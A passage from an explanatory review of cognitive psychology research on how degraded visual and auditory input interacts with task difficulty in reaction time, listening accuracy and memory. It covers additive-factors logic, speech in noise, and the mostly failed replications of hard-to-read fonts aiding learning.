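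Most of the slowing was thus additive. Sternberg concluded that people first build a cleaned-up visual representation of the digit and then compare it with memory. If they compared the raw image, the checkerboard should have slowed every comparison and left the intercept unchanged. If they compared only the digit's name, the checkerboard could not have changed the slope. He took the small rise in slope in the first session as a sign that some of the degradation survived the clean-up, and its decline in the second session as a sign that people learned to deal with the unchanging pattern.

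He also considered whether a degraded digit sometimes looked like two different digits, which would add comparisons without slowing any of them. With four digits in memory, this would have made people wrongly accept at least 9.5 percent of the digits outside the set, but the 20 original participants wrongly accepted 4.5 percent.

The evidence for learning is weak. Sternberg analysed the 12 people as six pairs, and the checkerboard steepened the slope for five pairs in the first session and three in the second. Its effect on the slope differed between sessions by 4.9 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.3, which is compatible with no change. The interaction in the first session also depends on the scale. The checkerboard slowed responses in that session by about 18 percent with one digit and 19 percent with four, so the effects of the checkerboard and the number of digits were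 nearly additive on a logarithmic scale.

### Common and rare words

In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as possible whether it is a real word. Stanners, Jastrzembski and Westbrook (1975) covered the screen with a sheet of acetate and found that the lower contrast slowed responses to common and rare words by similar amounts. *Reading Aloud: Qualitative Differences in the Relation Between Stimulus Quality and Word Frequency* (O'Malley and Besner, 2008) lists eight later papers with the same result. Two of these also found an interaction, but only when more than three seconds passed between trials.

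Degraded input slows people more on rare words than on common ones in some tasks but not in others. Yap and Balota (2007), in *Additive and interactive effects on response time distributions in visual word recognition*, used the same words in three tasks. Degradation slowed people about equally on rare and common words in lexical decision, where they judged whether a string of letters was a word (an additive effect). It slowed them more on rare words when they read the words aloud or sorted them by meaning (an over-additive effect). Geller and colleagues also found an over-additive effect under heavy blur when they asked readers to pick out animals.

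"Additive" in these studies means that researchers detected no interaction, so a small one may still exist. *To transform or not to transform* reanalysed three lexical decision experiments in raw milliseconds and found that degradation slowed responses to rare words by 5, 8 and 5 milliseconds more than responses to common ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all had the same sign, so a true interaction of about 6 milliseconds fits the data at least as well as exact additivity. The cause of the additivity is also disputed. Masson and Kliegl attributed it to the influence of the preceding trial, according to *Additive effects of word frequency and stimulus quality* (Balota, Aschenbrenner and Yap, 2013).

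When degradation slows easy and hard items by the same number of milliseconds, the result is difficult to explain with the diffusion model, in which an equal loss of drift rate slows already slow responses more. Ratcliff, who developed the model, fitted it to Yap and Balota's lexical decisions and found that degradation lowered the drift rate, lengthened the time to encode the letters and made people more cautious. Even with these changes, the model fitted responses to degraded words much less well than responses to clear ones.

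Yap and colleagues suspected that lexical decision differs from other tasks because people can do it by judging how familiar a string looks. Real words look more familiar than strings like "flirp", but poor print makes everything look less familiar, so readers may restore the image before judging it. To test this, the researchers replaced the usual non-words with strings that sound like real words, such as "brane", which makes familiarity a poor guide.

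With ordinary non-words, the effects of degradation and item difficulty were additive, both on average and across the range from fast to slow responses. With non-words that sound like real words, such as "brane", the averages still looked additive, but only because opposite interactions in different parts of the response-time distribution cancelled out.

### What else is in the list

O'Malley and Besner noticed another difference between the tasks. Lexical decision always includes non-words, while the experiments on reading aloud and sorting by meaning had used only real words. They asked 24 students to read 200 words aloud and another 32 to read the same words mixed with 200 non-words, in bright or dim letters on a black screen. The table shows the average time to start speaking, in milliseconds.

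| | Bright | Dim | Cost of dim print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only words, common | 470 | 576 | 106 |
| Only words, rare | 481 | 602 | 121 |
| Mixed list, common | 506 | 614 | 108 |
| Mixed list, rare | 513 | 624 | 111 |

Dim print slowed people by 15 milliseconds more on rare words than on common ones in the list of real words, and by 3 milliseconds more in the mixed list. The difference between lists was statistically significant, but only modestly (p = 0.04 across participants). In two further experiments with mixed lists, the extra slowing on rare words was 3 and 0 milliseconds.

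This contrast also holds when the average reaction times are compared as percentages or converted to speeds. When the list contained only words, rare words took 2.3 percent longer than common ones in bright print and 4.5 percent longer in dim print. In the mixed list, they took 1.4 percent longer in bright print and 1.6 percent longer in dim print.

O'Malley and Besner had predicted the result. Word knowledge helps people read a dim real word, but it can cause errors on a dim non-word, such as reading "flirp" as "flirt". They argued that when a list includes non-words, readers therefore finish identifying the letters before using word knowledge. Because these stages are separate, the effects of dim print and word rarity add. When the list contains only real words, the two processes overlap and the effects interact.

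The errors complicate this account. In the mixed list from the table, dim print raised errors from 1.4 to 3.3 percent on common words and from 1.8 to 5.3 percent on rare ones. Across all three experiments with mixed lists, this larger increase for rare words was significant, so some of the extra difficulty appeared as mistakes instead of slower responses. O'Malley and Besner divided the 96 readers in half by error rate and found the interaction only in the half that made more errors. They suggest that these readers sometimes ended the clean-up early. But the other half made errors on fewer than 1 percent of trials, so any interaction there would be hard to detect.

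### Help from a related word

In lexical decision, where people judge whether a string of letters is a word, degraded input slows responses to rare and common words by about the same amount. Both degradation and rarity do interact with semantic priming, the effect that makes people recognise "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse". Priming saves more time on degraded words than on clear ones, and more on rare words than on common ones. Lerner and Shriki (2014), in *Internally- and externally-driven network transitions*, attribute priming to several processes, some automatic and some strategic.

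All three findings are consistent with the additive-factors method if priming speeds up two stages, an early one that degradation slows and a later one that rarity slows. The findings also show that the effect of degradation depends on what makes a word hard. In lexical decision, degradation slows responses to rare and common words by about the same amount, but it slows responses to words without a helpful context more than responses to words with one.

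### Reading sentences at different ages

People rarely read isolated words, so researchers also track the eyes of people reading sentences. In earlier studies, making one word in a sentence faint slowed readers more on that word if it was rare, but making the whole sentence faint, as two studies did, slowed them about equally on rare and common words. The results may differ because a single faint word stands out and attracts unusual attention.

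Warrington and colleagues made whole sentences faint and found that this slowed reading more for rare words than for common ones, starting from the first time the eye landed on a word. In a second experiment, they made only the words ahead of the eye faint, and each word returned to full contrast as soon as the reader looked at it. The effects of faint previews and word rarity were then additive, which suggests that the interaction arises while a reader is looking directly at a faint word.

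The first experiment compared 16 readers aged 18 to 24, 16 aged 41 to 51 and 16 aged 65 or over. Faint print slowed the oldest group much more than the other two, which behaved alike. The additional delay on rare words was similar at every age, so Warrington and colleagues infer that faint print gives older readers extra trouble seeing the text but not recognising the words.

Three facts weaken that inference. Groups of 16 are small for detecting a difference between interactions. Six older volunteers could not read the faint text and were excluded from the analysis, so the study probably understates how much faint print hinders older readers. Word skipping also showed the age difference that the reading times did not. Readers often skip a word they have recognised from the corner of the eye, especially a common one. In faint print, the young and middle-aged readers still skipped common words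 more often than rare ones, but the older readers did not.

### Stages, cascades and feedback

Any theory of reading aloud has to explain why the effects of word rarity and poor print interact in one list and add in another. Robidoux and Besner describe three ways mental processes could pass information along.

- In discrete stages, each process completes its work before handing over the result.
- In cascaded processing, which McClelland proposed in 1979, a process passes on partial results as soon as it has any, so the next one starts while the first is still running.
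- In interactive activation, which McClelland and Rumelhart proposed in 1981, information also flows backwards. An F in the first position activates words that begin with F, and the word "frog" then strengthens the letters F, R, O and G.

Most computer models of reading aloud recognise words by interactive activation. Robidoux and Besner tested one of the most successful, the dual-route cascaded model. It detects the features of letters, then the letters, and then pronounces the string by two routes at once. One route looks up whole words in a mental dictionary, where common words have an advantage. The other converts letters to sounds by rule, so the model can read non-words.

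They ran 137 of O'Malley and Besner's words through the model and counted the processing cycles each word took. They degraded the input to 80, 60, 40 or 20 percent of its normal strength by weakening either the signal entering the feature detectors or the connections from features to letters. They ran every version with and without feedback between levels.

Removing the feedback made almost no difference to which effects interacted and which were additive, so for this purpose cascaded processing worked as well as interactive activation. The severity and location of the degradation mattered more. When the researchers weakened the connections to the letters, rarity and degradation interacted at every severity except the mildest, where the result was borderline. When they weakened the incoming signal in the model with feedback, the effects were additive at 80 and 60 percent and over-additive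 at 40 and 20 percent.

The model can therefore produce both human patterns, but it switches between them only when the severity of the degradation changes. Human readers switched without that change. Dim print slowed O'Malley and Besner's readers by 106 milliseconds on common words when the list had only words and by 108 when it was mixed, but the interaction was 15 milliseconds for the word-only list and 3 for the mixed list. No single degradation setting in the model reproduced both results for the same words.

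An earlier model by Plaut and Booth had a similar weakness. Besner, Wartak and Robidoux (2008) varied the strength of degradation in that model and found under-additive effects when degradation was weak, additive effects when it was moderate and over-additive effects when it was strong. Skilled readers, by contrast, show additive effects in lexical decision across a wide range of severities.

The model might be saved by supposing that non-words in the list make readers rely more on the rule-based route, which ignores word frequency. But readers would then show smaller frequency effects, read more slowly and have trouble with words that break the rules, such as "pint". Other researchers tried the idea in a related model, and Besner and O'Malley (2009) found that this model misread many such words, while human readers of the mixed lists did not.

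Robidoux and Besner prefer a hybrid in which reading is cascaded or interactive by default and at least one process becomes a discrete stage when non-words appear. They concede that this theory is complicated, since something in the mind must monitor the list and change the settings. The main argument for it is that the existing alternatives fail, so a better cascaded model could replace it. The human result it has to explain is also small, a 12-millisecond change in the size of an interaction, although the pattern has recurred in several experiments.

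### Does additivity prove separate stages?

If degradation and difficulty affect separate stages of processing, their effects on response time add. Critics have argued that additive effects do not imply separate stages, ever since McClelland showed that a cascaded system can also produce approximately additive effects under certain conditions.

In *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, Stafford and Gurney (2011) used the Stroop task to make their case. In this task, people name the colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in green ink. In the human experiment behind this work, 20 people named colours at five levels of saturation, from pale to deep. Pale colours and contradictory words both slowed them, but the two effects were additive, so the weaker input again slowed people no more on the harder items.

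Stafford and Gurney then built computer models of the task. In *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), on the blog Idiolect, Stafford explains that he altered a standard model to have either discrete stages or a single continuous stage. He reports that both versions could produce either additive effects or interactions without a change in their basic structure. If so, neither pattern is enough to infer how the mind is organised.

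Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that he had never claimed additivity proves there are separate stages. He argued that it makes them more probable, just as any successful prediction supports a theory, and that other evidence must then decide among the remaining theories. He also disputed the simulation. In the one-stage model, the extra delay from a contradictory word at the five levels of saturation was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 units. Under additivity these five numbers would be equal, but the largest is 77 percent above the smallest.

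Sternberg adds that the one-stage model is implausible because, in that model, a paler colour also delays recognition of the word. Word recognition speed probably depends on the word's brightness contrast with the background, which the experimenters held constant. The other models that produce additive averages, including McClelland's, all contain distinct processes that respond to different factors. On this reading, additivity is good evidence that degradation and difficulty affect different processes, and weaker evidence that one process finishes before the other begins.

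Mean reaction times alone cannot decide between stage and cascade models. If stage durations are independent, the stage model predicts additive effects on the variance of reaction times as well as on the mean. Roberts and Sternberg (1993) tested predictions of this kind on five data sets, and the stage model fitted better than the cascade model. In Yap and Balota's lexical decision data, degradation and word rarity also had additive effects on the variance and skew of the distribution. Yap and colleagues caution that such estimates are very noisy with about 50 responses per condition. A modest interaction in the variances, which would favour a cascade, could therefore easily be missed.

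## Does degraded input lower people's accuracy more on hard tasks?

People are slower to read dim print or a digit under a checkerboard, but they usually still answer correctly. When degraded input does cause mistakes, it matters whether trying harder could have prevented them. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow drew this distinction in 1975, and researchers who study speech in noise still use it.

### Data limits and resource limits

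Performance on a resource-limited task depends mainly on how much mental effort a person puts in, while performance on a data-limited task depends mainly on how much information the input contains. Knight, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening*, give a hearing test as an example of a data limit, because a better memory won't help a person hear a tone that is too quiet.

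Norman and Bobrow described this with a curve of performance against effort. Performance stays flat until effort reaches a minimum, then rises with effort until the person has extracted everything the input offers. Beyond that point, more effort doesn't help. Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, quotes their remark that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions".

Noise can lower the highest accuracy a listener can reach, or it can make accuracy rise more slowly with effort, so that the listener needs more effort to reach the same accuracy. Trying harder makes up only for the slower rise.

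Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, wrote the idea as a formula,

P = f(STP, R),

where P is performance, R is the effort invested and STP stands for "subject-task parameters", everything about the task and the person that effort cannot change at that moment. In their example, someone counts the roosters and hens in a barnyard. The light and the person's skill at telling a rooster from a hen are fixed, but the person chooses how much attention to give. Navon and Gopher thought "data" was too narrow a word for the fixed part, since it also includes practice and even finger dexterity. Their list puts the sensory quality and the predictability of a stimulus side by side, so an unpredictable sentence in noise is poor on two counts.

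### What each limit predicts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener has 10 units of effort available and loses 10 points of accuracy for each unit a task needs beyond that. An easy task needs 6 units, a hard one needs 9, and understanding noisy speech takes 3 more. In noise, the easy task needs 9 units, which is still within the limit, so accuracy stays the same. The hard task needs 12, so accuracy falls by 20 points. This pattern is over-additive, meaning that noise and difficulty together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

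The result depends on how much effort the tasks need in quiet. If they need 11 and 14 units, both already overload the listener, and noise lowers accuracy by 30 points on each. A shared pool of effort therefore predicts that noise lowers accuracy more on the hard task (an over-additive effect) when only that task exhausts the pool, and equally on both tasks (an additive effect) when both do.

A data limit can instead make noise lower accuracy more on the easy task. Suppose noise caps accuracy at 60 percent however hard the listener tries, and accuracy in quiet is 95 percent on the easy task and 70 percent on the hard one. If noise has no other effect, both scores fall to 60 percent. Accuracy drops 35 points on the easy task and 10 on the hard one, so the interaction is under-additive.

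That example assumes the hard task is hard because it takes more effort. Some items are hard because the listener needs more of the signal to get them right. A listener who catches only the vowel of a word may still identify the word if the rest of the sentence makes it predictable, but not if it doesn't. Noise that removes part of the signal will then lower accuracy more on the hard items, and the effects of noise and difficulty can be over-additive even when the listener isn't short of effort.

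Accuracy on easy and hard items therefore can't show which limit applies. It helps to know whether more effort, ability or time reduces the loss of accuracy.

### Predictable and unpredictable sentences

The sentence experiment in *Different Measures of Auditory and Visual Stroop Interference* tested 50 people over 60 with mild hearing loss. Each final word came in a predictable sentence ("We'll never get there at this rate") and an unpredictable one ("He's always had it at this rate"), but no listener heard both. The researchers set the speech 30 decibels above each person's threshold to make up for some of the differences in hearing.

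Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from −4 to −7 decibels roughly doubled the noise's power relative to the speech. Accuracy fell by almost the same number of percentage points on predictable and unpredictable words. The researchers transformed the scores to stretch differences near 0 and 100 percent, and found no significant interaction between noise level and word predictability.

Scores ranged from 41 to 88 percent, so the hard condition was not near the floor and the easy one was only moderately close to the ceiling. In logits, the heavier noise lowered accuracy more for predictable words. Unpredictable words look more fragile only if we compare the share of accuracy that remained under the heavier noise, which was 83 percent for predictable words and 72 percent for unpredictable ones. This study gives little support to the idea that noise lowers accuracy more when the context is unhelpful.

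### Common words and crowded neighbourhoods

Some words are hard to recognise because they sound like many others. In speech research, a word's neighbours are the words made by adding, dropping or changing one of its sounds, so "crab" and "rib" are neighbours of "crib". In *Recognizing spoken words* (1998), Luce and Pisoni used a computer to find the neighbours of 20,000 words. They then ran experiments in which people identified words in noise, decided whether a sound was a word, or repeated words aloud. The number and nature of a word's neighbours affected how quickly and accurately people responded.

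Their neighbourhood activation model holds that a sound activates all the words it resembles, and common words more strongly. The chance of hearing the right word is then its share of the total activation. In a simplified version, where all the neighbours are equally confusable, the odds of a correct answer are

odds = (s/q) × (F/N).

Here s is how well the sound fits the word that was spoken, q is how well it fits each neighbour, F is the word's frequency and N is the summed frequency of its neighbours. Noise lowers s/q by making the sound fit the spoken word less distinctively. A rare word with many common neighbours has a low F/N. The odds of identifying the word are the product of these two ratios, so noise and word difficulty are additive in logits.

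In percentage points, the effects of noise and word difficulty are over-additive for words that listeners usually get right. For example, if noise lowers s/q from 20 to 5, a word with F/N = 1 goes from 95 to 83 percent correct, and a word with F/N = 0.2 goes from 80 to 50 percent. The harder word loses 30 points and the easier one loses 12, although noise cuts the odds of a correct response to a quarter in both cases. The model produces this difference without assuming that listeners run out of effort.

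The 50 older listeners also heard 200 isolated words at signal-to-noise ratios of +1 and −2 decibels. The table shows the accuracies in percent and the drops in logits.

| Type of word | +1 dB | −2 dB | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, few neighbours | 82 | 76 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Common, many neighbours | 71 | 58 | 13 | 0.57 |
| Rare, few neighbours | 67 | 60 | 7 | 0.30 |
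| Rare, many neighbours | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0.37 |

Under the model, the words in the top row are easy and those in the bottom row are hard. Noise lowered accuracy by 2 points more on the hard words, but this difference disappears when accuracy is measured in logits, as the simplified formula predicts. None of the scores is near the floor or ceiling.

The other two rows fit less well. Rare words with few neighbours should have been easier than rare words with many, but listeners found them slightly harder. The study counted neighbours by spelling rather than sound, which may partly explain this. Common and rare words with many neighbours started at 71 and 72 percent, and the common words then lost 5 points more. If that difference is real, a change of scale could not easily remove it, because the starting scores are nearly equal. But its standard error is nearly 4 points if we treat the four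 averages as independent, and the study found no significant interaction involving noise.

The effect of word frequency on difficulty also depends on the speech task. Goldinger, Luce and Pisoni (1989) report that common words had an advantage in Luce and Pisoni's identification and word-judgement experiments. This advantage largely disappeared when people only had to repeat the word, but the effect of having many neighbours remained.

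### Complex sentences and hearing loss

Complex sentence structure plausibly takes more effort to understand. "The dog that chased the cat barked" is easier to follow than "The dog that the cat chased barked", although the words are the same. Wingfield and colleagues tested comprehension of time-compressed speech (recordings sped up by computer). *Interactions between acoustic challenges and processing depth in speech perception* reports that compression lowered comprehension more for sentences with complex syntax.

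If listening and comprehension draw on a shared pool of effort, accuracy should fall more on complex sentences, but a ceiling on simple sentences could produce the same pattern. If comprehension fell from 98 to 94 percent on simple sentences and from 90 to 75 percent on complex ones (invented figures), the drops would be 4 and 15 points but about 1.1 logits each. The interaction would remain on a logit scale only if accuracy on complex sentences fell considerably further. Time-compressing the speech also leaves listeners less time to think, so some of the extra drop on complex sentences may not come from reduced clarity.

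There is reason to expect hearing loss to impair comprehension more for complex sentences than for simple ones. *Cognitive aging and hearing acuity*, a review, describes a proposal that listeners briefly store both the exact words of a sentence and a summary of its meaning. They mostly rely on the summary, and go back to the words when their first interpretation fails. Listeners probably have to do this more often with complex sentences, and those with hearing loss have a poorer record of the words.

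Comparisons between groups of listeners give some evidence that hearing and difficulty interact. According to *Different Measures of Auditory and Visual Stroop Interference*, Sommers (1995) found in *The structural organization of the mental lexicon* that older listeners identified fewer hard words than younger listeners did, but about as many easy ones. This is the borderline kind of interaction described earlier, and scores near the ceiling on easy words could have hidden a difference between the groups. Older and younger listeners also differ in more than their hearing.

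### Who does better in noise?

As the signal gets worse, the advantage of people with better memory and attention should grow if noise makes listening resource-limited and shrink if it makes listening data-limited.

Several results suggest a data limit when degradation is severe. Knight and colleagues describe a study of older adults by Janse and Andringa. Hearing predicted performance better for filtered speech than for unfiltered speech, while working memory was a better predictor for unfiltered speech. O'Leary and colleagues added silent pauses to rapid speech to give people more time to think. The pauses improved recall of moderately degraded speech but not severely degraded speech.

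Knight and colleagues ran a larger test with 240 people. Each person heard a man and a woman speak different sentences at the same time and typed what one of them said. In the hardest condition, both voices reached both ears and used the same frequencies. The researchers made the task easier by sending each voice to a different ear, filtering the voices into separate frequency bands, or doing both. Listeners also took six tests of memory and attention, and the researchers combined the results into one score.

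Separating the voices by frequency helped at least as much as separating them by ear, and doing both helped most. People with higher cognitive scores did better overall and gained more from the separation. But the correlation between cognitive scores and performance was weakest in the hardest condition, where ability should matter most under an effort account. The researchers conclude that listening shifts gradually from data-limited to resource-limited as the signal improves.

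The choice of scale also affects this conclusion. If accuracy in the hardest condition is low, the logistic curve compresses the differences between able and less able listeners into a few percentage points, and random variation then weakens the correlation. A floor effect would therefore produce the same result as a data limit. Comparing listeners' abilities in logits, with enough sentences per person, would help to show whether able listeners still have an advantage that the test was not sensitive enough to measure.

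In *Different Measures of Auditory and Visual Stroop Interference*, older listeners took an auditory Stroop test, in which they had to name a speaker's sex while ignoring a misleading word, such as "mother" in a man's voice. Those who were worse at ignoring the word tended to recognise more isolated words in noise, and this relationship was stronger in heavier noise. The researchers had expected these listeners to be worse at hearing speech in noise, particularly in heavy noise. Scores on a visual Stroop test did not correlate with the auditory scores, so it is unclear whether either test measures a general ability used in listening.

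### Rabbitt's digits and the effortfulness hypothesis

Noise can also harm memory for words that people heard clearly. In 1968, Patrick Rabbitt played people lists of digits in which the early digits were always clear and the later ones were either clear or in noise. People recalled the early digits less well when the later ones were noisy. The later noise could not have made them mishear the early digits, so the result suggests that struggling to hear the later digits used up mental capacity they needed to remember the earlier ones.

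Under the more general effortfulness hypothesis, coping with a degraded signal takes mental resources, which leaves fewer for understanding and remembering the content. In 2005, McCoy and colleagues extended the hypothesis to people with hearing loss, who may have to make this extra effort in ordinary conversation. If the hypothesis is right, noise should do more harm when the listener is also doing something demanding.

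Researchers had cited Rabbitt's paper almost 500 times before anyone repeated the experiment directly. In *Recall of Speech is Impaired by Subsequent Masking Noise*, Guang, Lefkowitz and colleagues (2021) repeated it with a large online sample and found the same effect, which held for several ways of scoring and analysing the answers. The measurement scale matters little here, because the finding is only that recall was worse in one condition than in another.

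Rabbitt had also reported the effect for longer passages of prose, but this finding has not held up. In *Noisy speech impairs retention of previously heard information*, Brown, Sewell and colleagues (2024) played people a long passage whose second half was either clear or noisy, then tested their memory of the first half. They tested three signal-to-noise ratios. At one, people remembered the first half better when the second half was noisy, and at the other two, noise made no difference.

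They then reanalysed data from a replication of the digit experiment. Noise impaired memory only for the digits that came immediately before it. That would explain the failure with prose, because the questions came more than two minutes after the first half ended. Because the reanalysis compared odds ratios, the smaller effects of noise at some positions in the list were not simply a result of better recall there. Rabbitt's effect is real, but it seems to last for seconds, so it is weak evidence that a noisy classroom would erase what students learned a few minutes earlier.

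Other experiments added noise to the words people had to remember. In *Failing to get the gist of what's being said*, people recalled an average of 10.45 words per list without noise and 8.78 with it. In *Speech intelligibility and recall of first and second language words*, people recalled 47 percent of words at a signal-to-noise ratio of +12 decibels and 42 percent at +3. Relative to the variation in scores, noise had about twice as large an effect on recall as on a test of how well people could repeat the words (a Cohen's d of 1.01 against 0.50). This fits the effortfulness hypothesis, because the noise harmed memory more than hearing. But Cohen's d depends on how much people vary on each test, so the two effects may not be on comparable scales.

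Recall can fall even when listeners understand nearly everything. *Exploring short-term memory and listening effort in two-talker conversations* describes an experiment in which Surprenant asked people to repeat lists of unrelated syllables in order. Noise at +10 decibels made their recall worse, and noise at +5 made it worse still, although the speech was highly intelligible at both levels. Some syllables may still have been harder to hear than others, so mishearing could explain a small part of the loss.

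### A direct test of the interaction

Robertson and colleagues tested whether memorising competes with listening for the same resources by asking half of their listeners to memorise the noisy sentences they were judging. If it does, noise should have hurt this group more than the others.

The researchers found no credible interaction between noise and forewarning in accuracy, reaction time or later memory. Forewarned listeners took an average of 1.72 seconds to judge a sentence, compared with 1.31 seconds for the others. Their extra effort did not clearly improve their memory. Their scores were only slightly higher (0.74 against 0.58 on the sensitivity scale), and the difference could be zero.

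The accuracy result doesn't seem to be an artefact of a floor or ceiling. If listeners had no bias towards answering "true" or "false", their sensitivity scores correspond to about 78 percent correct at −2 decibels and 59 percent at −6. Guessing would give 50 percent, so accuracy in the heaviest noise was fairly close to the floor. But the sensitivity scale stretches scores there much as logits do, so the effects would probably be additive in logits as well.

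The researchers analysed reaction times on a logarithmic scale, where additivity means that noise slowed both groups by the same percentage. The forewarned group started out slower, so the same percentage added about 30 percent more milliseconds to its reaction times than to the other group's. A researcher who analysed raw milliseconds might have reported a small over-additive effect and taken it as support for the effortfulness hypothesis.

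The study had only 49 listeners and could barely detect the effect of forewarning, which reduced sensitivity by an estimated 0.22, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.40. Detecting whether that loss grew with noise is much harder with the same data, so the study could have missed a moderate interaction.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that noise limits how well people take in the sounds, while forewarning changes how they try to memorise them, and that these draw on separate resources. Navon and Gopher had proposed in 1977 that the mind has several mechanisms, each with its own capacity, and that two demands interfere with each other only to the extent that they use the same mechanisms. That can explain why the effects of noise and memorising were additive here, but it could equally have explained an interaction. Testing a theory of this kind requires specifying in advance which mechanisms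 noise and the harder task share.

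## Do people remember degraded text better or worse?

In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, listeners remembered sentences less well when the noise was heavier. But since the late 1980s, psychologists have run experiments in which people remembered words better after struggling to see them. A 2011 study in an American high school suggested that teachers could raise test scores by using a typeface that is harder to read, but later evidence mostly does not support this. In some laboratory experiments, people do remember single words better when they are hard to read, and much of the later research is about when this happens.

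### Masked words

In 1988, the psychologist James Nairne flashed words on a screen and covered each one almost immediately with a row of hash marks, a technique called backward masking. The word is visible for a tenth of a second or less, which is usually long enough to read it with some difficulty. People later remembered masked words better than unmasked ones, even when the masked words were on the screen for less time. In 1991, Elliot Hirshman and Neil Mulligan reported that masking improved both recall, in which people produce the words from memory, and recognition, in which they pick out the studied words from among new ones. This benefit is known as the perceptual-interference effect.

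Hirshman, Trembath and Mulligan (1994), in *Theoretical Implications of the Mnemonic Benefits of Perceptual Interference*, suggested that people remember masked words better because they compensate for the interrupted image in a way that strengthens memory. They also tested whether people work harder on masked words, rehearse them more, or see them as more distinctive, and found no evidence for any of these explanations.

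In the four experiments of *The Effects of Visual Masking on Recognition*, the benefit disappeared when people spelled out the words instead of reading them, and when they identified the masked words separately from the clear ones. The second result could matter in schools, because a handout printed entirely in a bad typeface has no clear text mixed in.

### Desirable difficulties

In 1994, the psychologist Robert Bjork wrote about "desirable difficulties", conditions that make learning harder at the time but improve later memory. For example, Hirshman and Bjork found in 1988 that people remembered a pair of words better if they had to fill in missing letters ("salt: p_pp_r") than if they read the complete pair ("salt: pepper"). Students and teachers tend to judge a lesson by how smoothly it went, so they may avoid effective methods like this one.

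Difficulty alone is not enough to improve memory. Filling in a word's missing letters helps because it makes people think about the word in a way that supports memory. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011), in *Fortune favors the bold (and the italicized)*, point out that prompting the same thinking without the extra difficulty would presumably work even better. A bad typeface doesn't obviously prompt any thinking about the content, so they needed a reason to expect it to help.

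They reasoned that readers who find a text hard to read feel less sure that they have mastered it, and so process it more carefully. In a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues, people were less confident about logic problems printed in a hard-to-read font but solved more of them. Support for this explanation weakened in 2015, when Meyer and colleagues published *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*.

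### Hard-to-read fonts in the laboratory and the classroom

In their first study, Diemand-Yauman and colleagues paid 28 people aged 18 to 40 to learn about three invented alien species, each with seven features, such as diet and eye colour. Some people saw the lists in black 16-point Arial, and others in a less familiar typeface in grey 12-point print. Everyone had 90 seconds to memorise the 21 features, spent about 15 minutes on unrelated tasks, and then answered questions on seven features chosen at random. The group with the clear print answered 72.8 percent correctly, and the group with the grey print answered 86.5 percent correctly.

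The difference is about one question out of seven. The reported test statistic (t = 2.3) implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true benefit of about 1 to 26 points. The two versions also differed in typeface, size and colour, so the study cannot show which of these mattered.

The second study took place at a high school in Chesterland, Ohio, with 222 pupils aged 15 to 18. The researchers found six courses in English, physics, chemistry and history in which the same teacher taught at least two groups of pupils. They randomly assigned some groups to receive the usual worksheets and slides in hard-to-read fonts such as Haettenschweiler, a heavy, narrow typeface. When they had only a paper copy, they blurred it by moving it on the photocopier. One teacher refused to use Haettenschweiler because he thought it was too hard to read, so his pupils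 got italic Comic Sans instead. The teachers did not know the hypothesis. After units lasting from a week and a half to nearly a month, the pupils took their normal class tests.

The researchers converted the test scores to standard deviations above or below the course average. Pupils with the hard-to-read materials averaged 0.16 and the others averaged −0.30, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. In a survey, the researchers found no sign that the fonts made pupils like the material less or feel more confused.

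This would be a large gain for a free change, but it is less certain because most of the difference comes from one course. In regular physics, pupils with hard-to-read materials scored 1.55 standard deviations higher, which is a huge gap for a typeface to produce. The differences in the other courses ranged from −0.04 in chemistry to 0.47 in honors physics. The simple average benefit across all six courses is 0.46, and it falls to 0.24 without regular physics.

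The researchers also assigned whole groups to a font but analysed the pupils as 222 independent people. Pupils in one group share classmates and lessons, so one able or badly behaved group can shift many scores together. The researchers compared average scores without adjusting for earlier grades. With so few groups, random assignment could easily have put stronger pupils in the hard-to-read condition, and the reported p-value below 0.001 understates the uncertainty.

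Diemand-Yauman and colleagues advised more research before schools adopted the idea. They expected that print could become too hard to read to be useful, and that less motivated pupils might give up. Nearly all the pupils at this school graduated, and 90 percent went on to further education.

### What happened when others tried

Many researchers followed up the result. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, pooled 25 articles covering 3,135 participants, including the 2011 experiments. The table gives the average effect of making material harder to perceive, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

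| Outcome | Effect of harder-to-perceive material |
|---|---|
| Recall | −0.01 |
| Transfer (using what was learned on new problems) | 0.03 |
| Judgements of learning | −0.43 |
| Learning time | 0.52 |

People noticed the difficulty, felt that they had learned less and spent more time on the material, but they remembered no more of it. The warning theory predicts the first three effects, though it also predicts better memory. The extra time may have gone into making out the letters. In a classroom, where time is limited, the added reading time would make hard-to-read material a poor choice even if it did not directly harm memory.

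An average effect of zero could hide a benefit for some people or materials and harm for others. Xie and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence that the effect on recall depended on the characteristics of the learners, the material or the experimental design. With 25 articles, they could have missed a moderate difference. Their result also applies only to learning from texts, not to the separate experiments on lists of masked or blurred words.

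In *Fortune is fickle*, Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2016) returned to the alien species in three experiments with similar materials, and none found an effect on recall.

The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice is Sans Forgetica, a typeface launched in October 2018 that has slanted letters and gaps in the strokes. Its designers hoped that readers would remember words better by filling in the gaps, as people do when they complete "p_pp_r". Geller and colleagues cite six papers that found no memory benefit over ordinary fonts, including *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning* (Geller, Davis and Peterson, 2020). Wetzler, Pyke and Werner reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

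Sans Forgetica may fail to improve memory because the gaps in its letters are too small to make readers generate the words. A reader of "p_pp_r" has to search memory for "pepper", but a reader of Sans Forgetica can still see every letter. However, *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* (Cui and Liu, 2022) cites one manuscript in which the font may have helped memory for words but not for numbers, and another study in which its effect depended on whether people expected a test.

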